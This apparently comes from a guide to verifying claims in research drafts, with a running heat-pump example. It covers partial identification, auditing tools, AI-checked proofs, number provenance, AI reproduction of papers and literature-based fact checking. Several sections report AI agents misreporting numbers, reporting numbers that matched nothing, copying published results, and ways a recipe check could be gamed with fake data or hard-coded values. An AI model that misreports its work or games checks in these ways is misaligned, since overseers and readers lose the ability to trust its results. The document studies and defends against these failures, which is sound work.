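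Comparing the groups' incomes is a common check on whether a lottery was fair. Sarfati and Vilfort explain that data can test only the observable consequences of a model. A large income gap is evidence against a fair lottery, but equal incomes don't prove the lottery was fair, because the groups could still differ in insulation or health. With only 28 households, a fair lottery could also produce an income gap by chance.

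When no assumption is safe enough to give a single estimate, Manski recommends reporting a range, an approach called partial identification. Suppose the comfort ratings of the 12 households that received the offer add up to 66, an average of 5.50, and those of the other 16 add up to 79, an average of 4.94. The difference is about 0.6. Nobody knows how the 16 would have rated their comfort if they had received the offer, but each rating would have been between 1 and 7. If all 28 had received the offer, their average would therefore have been between (66 + 16) / 28 = 2.93 and (66 + 112) / 28 = 6.36. The same reasoning puts the average without the offer between 3.25 and 5.82.

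The average effect in these households could then be anything from 2.93 − 5.82 = −2.89 to 6.36 − 3.25 = 3.11, so the data alone don't establish its direction. Stronger assumptions narrow the range. If income is the only thing to correct for, the income difference is 0.8, and the effect of income is between 0.3 and 0.6, then the true effect is between 0.12 and 0.36, before allowing for sampling error. It would be negative only if the effect of income were above 0.75. A program can compute that threshold, and the author and reviewers can then debate whether the effect of income could be that large.

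Ranges are less satisfying than single numbers, and Manski thinks researchers often make assumptions they can't defend to avoid reporting a range. He calls the result "incredible certitude". By this standard, "so the subsidy raised comfort" is a stronger claim than the draft can support.

### ARGUS and the evidence for assumptions

A reviewer who can't test an assumption can still ask what evidence a paper gives for it. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a system called ARGUS to do this for difference-in-differences studies. These studies compare the change in an outcome in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. If comfort rose by 0.6 points in homes with a subsidy and by 0.2 in homes without one, the estimated effect is 0.4 points. This estimate is correct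 only if comfort would have changed equally in both groups without the subsidy, an assumption called parallel trends.

ARGUS has a rubric with 11 parts. Besides parallel trends, it covers:

- whether people changed their behaviour before the policy began
- how the analysis handles places that adopted the policy at different times
- spillovers from affected to unaffected groups
- the choice of comparison group
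- the statistical specification
- the calculation of uncertainty
- the choice of sample period
- other policies introduced at the same time
- robustness tests
- the measurement of the data

Each part lists the assumption or requirement, a testable consequence, and the evidence a credible paper would include. For parallel trends, the evidence might be a graph of both groups' outcomes before the policy began.

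In ARGUS, a fixed program controls the order of the steps. For each part of the rubric, the program finds sections and captions that contain relevant words. A language model then rates how relevant each passage is. If none is relevant, ARGUS returns "unknown". Otherwise, a second call to the model rates the risk as low, medium or high, with reasons and citations to the paper. The fixed order makes the process easy to inspect, but the ratings still depend on a language model's judgment.

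Nobody knows the true effect of most policies, so Zhang and colleagues tested ARGUS by planting flaws in a short invented study. Some changes rewrote a section to describe a faulty method, and others deleted the evidence for an assumption. An early version of the test gave a perfect score because the planted text contained the exact phrases the detector looked for. After the team fixed this, ARGUS found 8 of 11 flaws, while a keyword search found 2. ARGUS returned "unknown" in the three cases it missed, where the evidence had been deleted.

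The retrieval step caused these misses. Without it, the same model, GPT-4o, found all 11 flaws when it read the whole study once for each part of the rubric. But the invented study was only a few sections long. In a larger test with 33 flaws, ARGUS caught 89% of the faulty methods and 45% of the deletions. False alarms also varied with the model. Claude Opus 4.8 caught every faulty method, but in 18 of 22 comparisons it also rated the sound version medium or high risk.

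ARGUS had more difficulty with real papers, returning "unknown" for about 40% of the ratings on 26 economics papers. Two people then rated five of these papers independently and settled their differences. ARGUS returned "unknown" for 22 of the 55 ratings on these five papers, although both people had found evidence in 19 of those 22 cases. In the other 33 cases, it rated the risk higher than they did 25 times and never rated it lower.

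Most of the excessive ratings occurred because ARGUS found a passage only loosely related to the assumption, treated the evidence as missing, and rated the risk as high. A rule that lowers such ratings to medium raised the number of matches from 8 to 25 out of 33. But Zhang and colleagues had designed the rule using the same five papers, and rating every risk as medium would have matched 26.

ARGUS is most useful as a list of things to check. The economics papers included no evaluations of climate policy in the narrow sense, so ARGUS's performance on the papers it was built for is unknown. It also wouldn't fit sentence 6, which compares two groups at a single time, with no earlier measurement of comfort.

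### Checking AI-written economic theory

Economic theory starts from stated assumptions, so it should be easier to check than a causal claim about 28 homes. Two papers from 2026 show how much the methods of checking differ. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) tried three ways of using AI on the same open problem, designing incentives that discourage students from choosing easy courses and instructors from inflating grades.

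In the first, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a proof under strict instructions to justify every step and flag every doubt. In the second, Claude proposed results and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, tried to refute them. Koren decided which objections were right, and simulations with random numbers tested some claims. In the third, a team of agents worked on separate parts of the problem, marked every unproved step, and submitted each part to an AI reviewer for approval.

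Codex exposed three false claims. One was that payments to instructors could always add up to zero, so that the scheme would cost nothing. With two instructors, the objection takes only a few lines. Let G₁ and G₂ be their average grades and s₁ and s₂ the shares of students they attract. Each instructor's payment is −b × log(share) plus an amount that depends only on the other instructor's grades. For the payments to cancel, we would need:

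b log s₁ + b log s₂ = h₁(G₂) + h₂(G₁)

Differentiating both sides with respect to G₁ and then G₂ makes the right side zero, because neither term contains both grades. The left side becomes 2bk²s₁s₂, where k measures how strongly higher grades attract students. That expression is positive whenever b and k are positive, so no smooth payment rule can balance the budget.

The objection came from another model, but anyone who can differentiate a logarithm can confirm it. Koren found that a substantial share of Codex's objections were false alarms, such as complaints about standard conventions, but didn't count them. The AI reviewer in the third method also helped by rejecting a scheme for rewarding honest grading, because an instructor who always gave the same answer would score −1.130, better than an honest instructor's −1.348.

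The single proof looked the most finished but was checked the least. Two of the three methods independently produced the same central formula, which is some reassurance, but both used Claude and could share its mistakes. Koren used no proof assistant and warns that the mathematics in the paper remains unverified.

Andrews and Mikusheva, who wrote *AI in Econometric Theory* (2026), had worked since 2019 on the weaknesses of two-stage least squares, a standard method for estimating causal effects. The method relies on an instrument, something that changes who gets a treatment and affects the outcome only through that treatment. For example, a lottery for heat pump subsidies could be the instrument in a study of how heat pumps affect comfort. An instrument is weak if it barely changes who gets the treatment, as when few lottery winners install a heat pump.

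GPT-6 Astra proved that two-stage least squares is inadmissible with three or more instruments, meaning that another estimator's average squared error is never higher and is sometimes lower. The model also supplied formulas for better estimators, which Andrews and Mikusheva had been unable to find. They reviewed the AI-written paper and its proofs both themselves and with AI systems, and released a Lean formalization. For some constants in the new estimators, the proof depends on a finite list of conditions, which a program verified in exact arithmetic.

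These checks provide different kinds of evidence:

| Check | What decides the result | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| A model reviews its own proof | The same model's opinion | The model noticed no error |
| A second model attacks the proof | Another model's opinion, until someone confirms the objection | The second model found no error |
| Simulation with random numbers | A calculation | The claim held in the cases tried |
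| A person reads the proof | Expert judgement | The reader found no error |
| Exact arithmetic | A calculation without rounding | The listed conditions hold |
| Lean | A proof checker | The formal theorem follows from its assumptions |

Among formal checks, only exact arithmetic and Lean can establish a result. A simulation can refute a general claim with one clear counterexample, but it can't prove the claim. Someone also has to confirm that the Lean theorem means the same thing as the paper's.

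The theorem assumes normally distributed estimates whose variances and correlations are known exactly. In practice, researchers have to estimate the variances and correlations too, and the paper doesn't prove that the new estimators are still better when they do. Simulations based on 70 published analyses suggest that the gains would usually be tiny. When the simulations used the effects estimated in those analyses, the new estimators reduced the average squared error by less than 0.1% on average and by at most 3.7%.

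## Tracing reported numbers to the data behind them

A 12% fall in electricity use breaks no rule of logic, physics or statistics, so sentence 7 of the draft, "Electricity use fell by 12% in the second winter", passes every check so far. A simulator might even support it, because slightly milder weather can produce a fall of that size. The number can still be wrong, because it depends on what the meters in these 28 homes recorded. Suppose the meter file gives these totals:

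| Winter | Electricity (kWh) | Fall from the winter before |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the trial | 100,000 | |
| First | 87,900 | 12.1% |
| Second | 84,560 | 3.8% |

The draft reports the first winter's fall as the second winter's. A program that searches the researcher's results for "12" finds 12.1, which rounds to 12, and accepts the sentence. To catch the error, a checker needs the number's provenance. *Paper Pilot* (2026), which describes a system for writing scientific manuscripts, lists what a provenance record should contain: the version of the code, a hash of the data (a short code that changes if the data change), the random seed, the software environment, the logs and the outputs. A citation can't replace this record, because an earlier paper can't confirm a new measurement.

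### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* examines what goes wrong with the numbers when AI agents write whole papers. The papers come from Into the Unknown, a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems. A language model judged each of the 135 submissions four times, and only 21 passed the integrity test.

Few of the failures were outright cheating. The criterion against hard-coded values failed only 1% of the time, compared with 52% for criteria on whether the paper matched the code and 38% for criteria on tracing numbers. In a typical failure, a paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs recorded 320.

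Annotators then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions and set aside 45 as settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, they traced 158 to the right result. Another 47 were misattributed, meaning they matched a value in the agent's files that belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and 6 matched nothing. Misattribution accounted for 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, but the sample contained too many easily traced numbers, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%.

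One paper reported a cost multiplier of 1.57, but that value came from a log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. Another reported a standard deviation from a different run as the method's error. The six numbers with no match may have been invented, or an agent may have calculated them while writing and never saved them.

These figures come from one benchmark, and the annotators belonged to the research team. When one of them relabelled 20 numbers, a quarter of the labels changed, always towards "wrong source". The counts of misattribution may therefore be too low.

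### Finding the number is not enough

A check that tested whether a number appeared anywhere in the agent's files accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in the other. Result files contain so many values that a wrong number usually matches one of them.

The checker in *Beyond fabrication* also compares words. Let C be the set of content words around the number in the paper, and E the set of words in the label of a matching entry. The score is:

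score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

If we use only sentence 7 as context, C contains the five words "electricity", "use", "fell", "second" and "winter". Suppose the results file labels the 12.1 "electricity fall first winter". The two sets share two words and have seven distinct words in total, so the score is 2 / √(7 × 5) = 0.34. This is above the threshold of 0.12, so the wrong entry passes this step.

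The checker then repeats the search with ten decoys, which are nearby values that the paper did not report. For 12%, these are the even numbers from 2 to 22, apart from 12. The decoy 4 matches the 3.8 labelled "electricity fall second winter", which shares three words with the sentence and scores 0.55. The checker certifies a number only if its match scores higher than every decoy's, so it would not certify the 12%. This is partly luck, because if the second winter's fall had been 5.1%, no decoy would have matched it and the checker could have certified the error.

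Of the 211 numbers, the checker certified 85, and the annotators had traced 78 of those to the right result. After correction for the sampling, the checker certifies only about 23% of numbers. The annotators could trace most of the uncertified numbers, 57% in one sample and 72% in the other. The checker often missed these because the sentence reported several numbers or because an unrelated entry had a similar label. The verdict for an uncertified number should therefore be "unresolved" rather than "contradicted".

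A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the same numbers using the evidence the annotators had seen. It recognized 95% of the traceable numbers, compared with 49% for the checker, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, all of them misattributed, compared with 7 for the checker. Because the model accepted about twice as many numbers overall, the error rates among accepted numbers were similar, at about 11% for the model and 8% for the checker. The two methods work best together; in a test on separate data, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable.

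The checker also ran on 99 of the submissions. On average, it certified 76% and 63% of the numbers from two OpenAI agents, but only 8% to 17% from the other seven agents. The benchmark's judge had scored one of those seven, Opus 5.5, almost as high as the second OpenAI agent. The judge applied only two or three number-tracing criteria per paper, so it may have checked the main results and missed problems elsewhere.

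### A recipe for every number

A checker that reads a finished paper has to guess which calculation a number came from. The writer should know, so Nguyen and Bagci built PaperAnchor to make an AI agent record it. Each time the agent adds or changes a number, it attaches an invisible tag and writes a recipe, a short Python function that calculates the number from the raw data. A recipe for sentence 7 might be:

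```
@source("fall_w2", means="fall in electricity use, second winter against first (%)")
def fall_w2():
    rows = load("data/meters.csv")
    first = sum(r["kwh"] for r in rows if r["winter"] == 1)
    second = sum(r["kwh"] for r in rows if r["winter"] == 2)
    return 100 * (first - second) / first
```

PaperAnchor runs the recipe and compares its unrounded result, r, with the printed number, v. If v has d decimal places, the two must satisfy:

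|r − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

For a printed 12%, d is 0, so the recipe must return a value between 11.5 and 12.5. The recipe here returns 3.80, so the number fails. PaperAnchor sends the agent the value 3.80, with instructions to check that the recipe calculates the quantity described in the sentence and then correct the number.

Two more rules make it harder to pass with a fake recipe. The recipe must read at least one data file, and every file it reads must be unchanged since the start of the session. Without the second rule, the agent could save a file containing the number 12 and read it back. Prose notes don't count as data, because they may be out of date.

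The recipe also can't contain the printed number as a constant or call a rounding function. Otherwise, a recipe could read the meter file, ignore it and return 12. The rules as described might still allow a recipe that returns 6 + 6, but no agent in the main tests changed a recipe to fit a wrong number.

Nguyen and Bagci tested this approach on numbers that AI agents had added or changed while revising papers. In a random sample of 300, about 4% were wrong. One paper reported a difference of 48 episodes out of 200 as 48 percentage points instead of 24. People recalculated 122 of the numbers by hand and found 16 errors. Rerunning recipes caught 14 of them, while a program that looked up stored values caught 3. An AI auditor running on Opus caught 12, and together the recipes and the auditor caught all 16.

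The recipes also raised false alarms on 24 of the 193 numbers that two AI audits had judged correct. In some cases the recipe calculated the wrong quantity, and in others it read a prose note or was missing.

### Where to run the check

These tests are part of AnchorBench, which Nguyen and Bagci built to find out where in the writing process a number check should run. They tested AI reviewers first, because many AI writing systems revise a paper until a reviewing model's score stops rising. Three Claude models reviewed several versions of 60 recent papers, including one version of each in which five numbers contradicted the rest of the paper.

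More than nine in ten reviews of that version quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, though this count includes the reviews' summaries, where some reviewers may have repeated a wrong number without noticing the contradiction. The average score fell by only 1.6 to 3.3 points out of 100, depending on the model, while two reviews of the same unchanged paper differed by 2.0 to 4.8 points. Even removing the experiments section and every table lowered the score by only 6.3 points with Opus and 0.1 with Haiku, the smallest model. A review score is therefore a poor guide to whether a paper's numbers are right.

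The main experiment used 24 drafts, based on eight research projects. Each had up to six planted errors, 138 in all. Most made the paper's own method look 6% to 13% better, and the rest changed a last digit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised each draft in response to a review, with the check in one of several places:

| Check | Errors left per paper | Errors corrected, out of 138 | Agent turns per paper |
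|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3.08 | 61 | 7.1 |
| Optional tool, described in the prompt | 2.96 | 67 | 6.6 |
| Random refusal of edits, without a check | 2.71 | 73 | 16.5 |
| Opus audit at the end | 0.12 | 135 | 14.0 |
| Automatic message after each edit | 0.00 | 137 | 8.7 |
| Automatic refusal of edits that fail | 0.00 | 138 | 19.9 |
| Recipe fills in the number | 0.00 | 138 | 7.8 |

The optional tool left about as many errors as no check. The three automatic versions of PaperAnchor removed every error, including one that the agent deleted instead of correcting. Random refusals added turns but removed few errors, so the improvement came from the recalculated value rather than the interruption. Refusing edits that failed the check was no better than sending a message and took more than twice as many turns.

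Haiku and Opus did better than Sonnet with the optional tool. Haiku left 0.83 errors per paper and Opus left none, though both took at least five times as many turns as Sonnet. Nguyen and Bagci didn't test Haiku or Opus without any check, so the tool may not be why these models did better. With automatic messages, all three models left no errors.

Sonnet also corrected all 96 flattering errors when the lead author told it in a note not to weaken the headline results. An agent trained or rewarded to protect a result might behave differently.

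The perfect scores come from favourable conditions. Every planted error was in a number that already had a working recipe, so the agent only had to accept the recalculated value. An agent writing a new paper also has to get the recipe right. The requirement also led agents to add fewer numbers, 10 to 13 per paper instead of about 31. That is probably worthwhile for a results section, but some useful analyses may have been lost.

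### When the recipe calculates the wrong thing

If the recipe for sentence 7 compared the first winter with the winter before the trial, it would return 12.1 and the wrong sentence would pass. This could happen even if the description referred to the second winter, because PaperAnchor doesn't compare the description with the code. Both errors that the recipes missed in the hand-checked sample were of this kind. In one, a recipe counted 14 data series, but two were variants of others, so the right answer was 12.

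A wrong recipe can also lead an agent to introduce an error into a correct sentence. Suppose the draft correctly gave the fall as 4% and the recipe returned 12.1. An agent that trusted the recipe would change the 4 to 12, much as models made correct simulation files wrong to match a wrong specification. PaperAnchor's instruction to check the recipe first reduces this risk, but the agent still has to notice the mistake.

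A second reader can help, but should calculate the number from the sentence and the raw data before looking at the recipe. In an early audit, AI auditors that could read the recipes reported 40 errors. In a repeat audit, auditors without the recipes disagreed with 17 of those. In about ten of the 17, the first auditor had followed a recipe that calculated a different quantity.

### Reanalysing published papers

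Published papers seldom include step-by-step instructions for computing their results, but many authors share their data. AI agents can try to reproduce the published results from this data, and their success depends partly on what else they are given.

Tracing a reported number is easiest when the paper's code is available as well as its data. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Nearly all of the tasks involved results that people had already reproduced by running the code. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. They got every task right for 78.0% and 35.8% of the papers, respectively. Codex often failed to get old code running, for example when the code referred to folders on the original author's computer.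 Both models are now out of date.

Ten of the tasks had missing data or code, so the right answer was that the result could not be reproduced. Both agents gave this answer every time when they had only the research files. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code was right 63.3% of the time and Codex 90.0%, because they sometimes copied the printed number. An agent checking sentence 7 should therefore receive the meter file and the question, but not the 12%.

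In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data, a description of the methods and blank tables from 48 papers that people had already reproduced, but withheld both the code and the results. Between 85% and 91% of the regression coefficients from the three best agents had the same sign as the published ones. Always guessing a positive sign would have been right 68% of the time.

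The best agent also got more than 80% of its coefficients within 1.96 standard errors of the published value. That margin can be wide. For a comfort difference of 0.6 points with t = 2.20, any estimate from about 0.07 to 1.13 would fall within it.

Many mismatches arose because the papers left out details. One paper didn't specify which code in the data stood for Democrats, so one agent guessed 100 and another correctly guessed 200. The counts of such causes are rough, because a language model assigned the causes and people confirmed only 33 of the 49 assignments they checked.

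In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a 1996 study of musical taste, where the method for identifying Hispanic respondents wasn't fully explained. Their system revised its code up to 100 times to match each published table. In one model, it estimated the effect of education at −0.332, close to the published −0.322, but its sample had 758 people instead of 787. Because the system had access to the published values, a close match doesn't show that it followed the original method.

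An exact match is less likely when the agent has to choose the analysis itself. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data, the paper and a plain-language claim from each of 180 studies. The model produced a usable estimate for 169. It reached the same conclusion as the original study in 80% of those, but its effect size was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one in only 24%. Some of the data came from later replications, where a close match was less likely.

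Human researchers had reanalysed 84 of the studies, and the model produced a usable estimate for 82 of those. Of these 82, the model agreed with the original conclusion in 95% and the humans did in 83%. The model's effect sizes matched the originals in 40% and the humans' in 28%. This doesn't show that the model was more accurate, because the humans were free to choose quite different analyses. Removing the methods section did not change how often the model's effect sizes matched across the full set, so the model may have chosen its analysis mainly from the claim and the columns in the data.

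Results for medical papers are similar. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong et al., 2026) tested an agent on 2,190 claims from 20 papers that used a US cancer registry. The agent reproduced 77.4% of the claims. Of the 420 clear failures, 59.8% involved missing or revised data, and 11.4% were the agent's own errors. A failed reproduction should therefore leave a claim unresolved until someone finds the cause.

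### Other reasonable analyses

A number that can be reproduced exactly can still depend on one choice of method. In the heat-pump trial, leaving out families who were away for a month might change the 3.8%. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had agents list such choices for ten papers from a management journal, reject the invalid ones and run the rest. The agents reproduced the original estimates in all ten papers. Under the alternative choices, the effect usually kept its direction but often lost statistical significance. For two papers, no valid alternative gave a significant result in the published direction.

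Those findings depend on an AI agent's judgement of which alternatives are valid. Liu and colleagues used a similar approach on the cancer papers and flagged 9.5% of the fully reproduced findings as sensitive to a choice of method. Experts reviewed ten of the flagged cases and found that in nine, the agent had not shown that a defensible alternative would change the conclusion. The tenth needed further review.

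The code for the alternatives can also be wrong. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), an auditing agent found errors that needed fixing in the reanalyses of 49 papers. After the last round of audits, 108 serious problems remained across 69 papers, and 14 of them could change the estimates. A person should check both the choice of method and the code before anyone uses an alternative result to dispute a paper.

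## Checking claims against the published literature

Sentence 8 of the draft reads, "Earlier trials found the same." No equation or ontology describes what other researchers found, and the meter file covers only these 28 homes. To check this claim, like many others in a research text, a person or program has to find published evidence and judge whether it supports the claim, refutes it or leaves it unsettled.

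### What "the same" means

The sentence comes straight after the one about electricity, so "the same" probably means the 12% fall in the second winter. It could also mean the rise in comfort. Suppose a search finds three earlier trials:

| Trial | Electricity use in the second winter | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fell by 11% | Not measured |
| B | Fell by 4% | No change |
| C | Not measured | Rose |

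If "the same" means a fall of any size, trials A and B support the sentence and C neither supports nor refutes it. If it means a fall of about 12%, A supports it and B refutes it. If it means higher comfort, C supports it and B refutes it. The meter file showed that the true fall was 3.8%. Once the author corrects sentence 7, trial B agrees instead of trial A, so a checker should repeat the check on sentence 8 whenever sentence 7 changes.

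The trials also have to be comparable. *Experiments or Outcomes?* (Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro, 2026) uses the claim that one extra glass of water a day lowers blood pressure. Existing trials of extra water may have tested litres instead of a glass, measured different outcomes or reached mixed results. Similarly, a trial where heat pumps replaced electric heaters provides little evidence about homes where they replaced gas boilers, because electricity use would fall in the first case and rise in the second.

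Most readers would take "earlier trials found the same" to mean that the relevant trials generally agree. A program that stops at the first supporting trial would report the claim as supported and miss any trial that contradicts it, so it has to search for contradicting trials too.

### Finding the right passage

This kind of check took its current form in 2020 with SciFact, a dataset by David Wadden and colleagues. *Matter-of-Fact* (Jansen, Hassan and Wang, 2025) reports that SciFact's annotators wrote claims based on sentences that cited a paper. The dataset contains about 1,400 biomedical claims to be checked against 5,000 abstracts. For claims with evidence, it also marks the sentences that justify the verdict. A successor, SciFact-Open, expands the collection to 500,000 abstracts, which makes the evidence harder to find.

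After finding a paper, a checker has to choose passages from it. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* describes a typical method. One program scores each sentence by how close its meaning is to the claim's, and another scores it by how many words they share. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the system combines them:

R = 0.9 × (similarity of meaning) + 0.1 × (overlap of words)

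Suppose the claim is "electricity use fell in the second winter". A paper contains the sentence "consumption dropped by a tenth in year two", with scores of 0.9 for meaning and 0.2 for words, so R = 0.83. It also contains "we measured electricity use in the second winter with smart meters", with scores of 0.7 and 1.0, so R = 0.73. The sentence with the result ranks higher. With equal weights, the sentence about smart meters would rank higher, although it gives no result.

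For 56% of 166 SciFact claims, the top-ranked sentence was one that the annotators had marked as evidence. For 94% of the claims, the top five sentences included at least one marked as evidence, though not necessarily all of them.

Abstracts often leave out the detail a claim depends on. The system in *DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) therefore reads the abstract first and turns to the full paper only if the abstract doesn't settle the claim. It retrieved 95% of the abstracts for 412 cited papers, but only 81% of the full texts. A claim may therefore remain unresolved because the evidence is behind a paywall.

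### How well models judge the evidence

Sadeghi and colleagues tested DEEPSCIVERIFY on SciTance, a dataset derived from SciFact with claims drawn from real citation sentences. The test is close to what an author needs, which is to check whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. DEEPSCIVERIFY gave the right verdict for 86.7% of the test claims, compared with 82.2% for GPT-4 reading only the abstracts. The test set has 91 claims, so the gain is about four claims. GPT-3.5 wrote the contradicted claims by negating real ones, and a plain negation is easier to spot than most errors in a draft.

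The models made different kinds of mistakes. In a larger sample of 565 claims, again with only the abstracts, GPT-5.4 answered "not enough information" for 33% of the claims that the abstract supported. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "supports" for 34% of the claims that the abstract didn't settle. The second mistake is worse for an author checking sentence 8, because a claim that the evidence doesn't settle would be marked as supported.

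GPT-4 did slightly worse with access to full papers than with abstracts alone. DEEPSCIVERIFY was also more likely to report support where there was none when a language model chose the passages than when a similarity search did. A passage can be about the right trial and outcome without supporting the claim being checked.

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* tested three small models on 448 claims from SciFact and 1,587 from CliniFact, a dataset about clinical research. Qwen3 8B had a macro-F1 score of 0.79, Llama 3.1 8B 0.72 and Mistral 7B 0.64. Macro-F1 weights the three verdicts equally, and a perfect score is 1. Qwen3's "support" verdicts were right 94% of the time, but it missed more than a third of the supported claims. All the contradicted claims came from SciFact and all the unsettled ones from CliniFact, so the scores partly reflect differences between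 the datasets.

In the experiment, an older type of model, trained to compare pairs of sentences, also judged the same evidence. Whenever it disagreed with the language model, the verdict became "not enough evidence". This lowered the scores of all three language models. For Qwen3, it corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 right ones, because the second model was much weaker.

Systems can score much higher when a test supplies the evidence. In SciClaimEval, each claim comes with a table or figure from the paper, which may have been altered to make the claim false. *SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 98.0 out of 100 on macro-F1 for the 917 test claims. But most claims appear twice, once with the original evidence and once with an altered copy. The system matched the two appearances by their wording and marked the one with the stronger evidence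 "supported". On the development set, this matching raised the share of pairs with both verdicts right from 72.2% to 93.5%. The 98.0 probably depends on it too, and someone checking a new draft has no altered copy to compare with.

Scores also depend on which verdicts count as different. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) reports 87.3% accuracy on 809 claims that it attributes to SciFact-Open, although 809 is the size of SciFact's training set. It merges "refuted" and "not enough information" into a single verdict, "unsupported". An author needs to keep the two apart, because sentence 8 has to change if earlier trials refute it but may only need another search if the evidence doesn't settle it.

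### When the facts are right and the combination is wrong

Suppose a published trial had 40 homes, and electricity use fell in the 10 with underfloor heating but not in the 30 with radiators. A draft describes the trial like this: "Electricity use fell in the homes with underfloor heating, so most homes in the trial saved electricity." The first half matches the paper. The second half is false, but no single sentence in the paper refutes it, so a reader has to combine the results with the number of homes in each group to see the error.

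Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, tested whether language models notice such errors, which they call compositionally infeasible claims. They started with true claims from three existing datasets based on clinical trial reports, tables and charts. For each claim, GPT-5-mini listed five facts stated directly in the evidence. It then wrote three statements that each combined at least two facts, and three conclusions that each combined at least two of those statements. Next, it falsified one statement or conclusion, for example by widening its scope, and wrote a new claim that left the five facts intact. One of the researchers reviewed 685 of these claims and kept 583. Most of the rejected claims were ambiguous.

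The table shows how often four of the models accepted false claims. The first number in each cell is for ordinary false claims, in which one prominent detail is wrong, and the second is for the new ones.

| Model | Clinical trials | Tables | Charts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.9% / 11.3% | 7.0% / 9.0% | 7.5% / 12.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4% / 13.8% | 7.5% / 10.5% | 5.2% / 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 13.4% / 26.1% | 11.0% / 26.0% | 12.7% / 39.4% |
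| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9% / 26.6% | 19.0% / 33.0% | 40.8% / 49.3% |

All eight commercial models in the test accepted more of the new claims than of the ordinary false ones. The models that accepted the fewest new claims also accepted relatively few true ones. On charts, GPT-5.4 accepted 55.9% of the true claims and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 52.6%, compared with 75.6% for Gemini 3.0 Flash.

Liu and colleagues infer that models tend to check the most prominent part of a claim and accept the whole claim if the evidence supports that part. Older tests couldn't reveal this because the error was always in the prominent part. To find the cause, the researchers gave the models the five facts as a separate list, but this didn't consistently improve the results. Adding the statements that combined the facts did help. They also gave Gemini 3.0 Flash stricter instructions, including one to list every part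 of the claim before judging it. The model then rejected more false claims, but also more true ones. They conclude that the models can find the facts but often fail to combine them, and that better instructions don't fix this.

The first inference fits the results well. The evidence about the cause is weaker, because some of the errors were in the combining statements. For those claims, giving a model the correct statements also gave it the answer. Nobody measured how often people accept these claims, and the one reviewer had seen which statement was false. The models are no longer the newest, and GPT-5.4's rates are already fairly low.

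A formal model can catch this kind of error because a solver has to satisfy every constraint at once, including those from less prominent parts of the claim. In the trial with 40 homes, "most" requires that more than 20 saved electricity, but only 10 did.

The same applies to physical limits. Suppose a draft claims that an air-source heat pump using 350 watts of electricity replaced the 4,600 watts that a house was losing, at 20 °C inside and −3 °C outside. A literature search might find support for each of these figures:

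- Some heat pumps do run on 350 watts.
- Some houses do lose 4,600 watts.
- Heat pumps do keep houses at 20 °C in such weather.

Any two of these can also be true together. For example, 350 watts could be enough on the same day in a better-insulated house. But the thermodynamic limit from the check on sentence 4 gives the least electricity that any such pump could use:

4,600 × (293.15 − 270.15) / 293.15 ≈ 361 watts

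The three figures therefore can't all be true, and a program that checks the claim against the formula will reject it even if every paper the program found supports one part of the claim.

This works only if someone has written down the relevant constraints and the translation keeps every part of the claim. If the translator drops the outdoor temperature, the solver can assume a milder day and find the claim consistent. Splitting a sentence into separate claims carries a similar risk if the checker never recombines them. Liu and colleagues didn't test a formal checker, and many of their cases would be hard to formalize. Some extend a clinical result to patients outside the trial, and catching that would require explicit rules about which patients the result covers.

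### Feasible claims and supported claims

A literature search can also give the wrong answer about what is possible, because it checks whether a claim has been published rather than whether it is feasible. If a paper mistakenly reported that a heat pump delivered 14 units of heat per unit of electricity, the search would find support for sentence 4. The search would also find no evidence for a new pump design that was unusually efficient but possible.

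*SciFy* describes a programme, funded by the US military's research agency, DARPA, to measure the feasibility of scientific claims by breaking them into parts that software can check. The evidence may include scientific principles, data and simulation results. The programme also requires each claim to be judged as a whole, since the parts of a technology may be feasible separately but unrealistic in combination.

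Costello, Mayfield and colleagues (2026), in *SFBench*, present a test from this programme. Ten experts wrote 197 new claims about batteries, aerospace alloys, superconductors and thin-film semiconductors. A claim is feasible if a skilled team with enough resources could achieve it using current science and technology. The experts rated each claim on a five-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---:|---|
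| +2 | Extremely likely to be feasible (95% confident) |
| +1 | Somewhat likely |
| 0 | No strong argument either way |
| −1 | Somewhat unlikely |
| −2 | Extremely unlikely to be feasible (95% confident that it isn't) |

One claim is that an alloy of vanadium, iron, cobalt, nickel and platinum superconducts at up to 5.18 degrees above absolute zero. An expert rated it −2, because iron, cobalt and nickel are magnetic at that temperature and magnetism tends to destroy this kind of superconductivity. The expert could judge this from general principles without a paper about this alloy.

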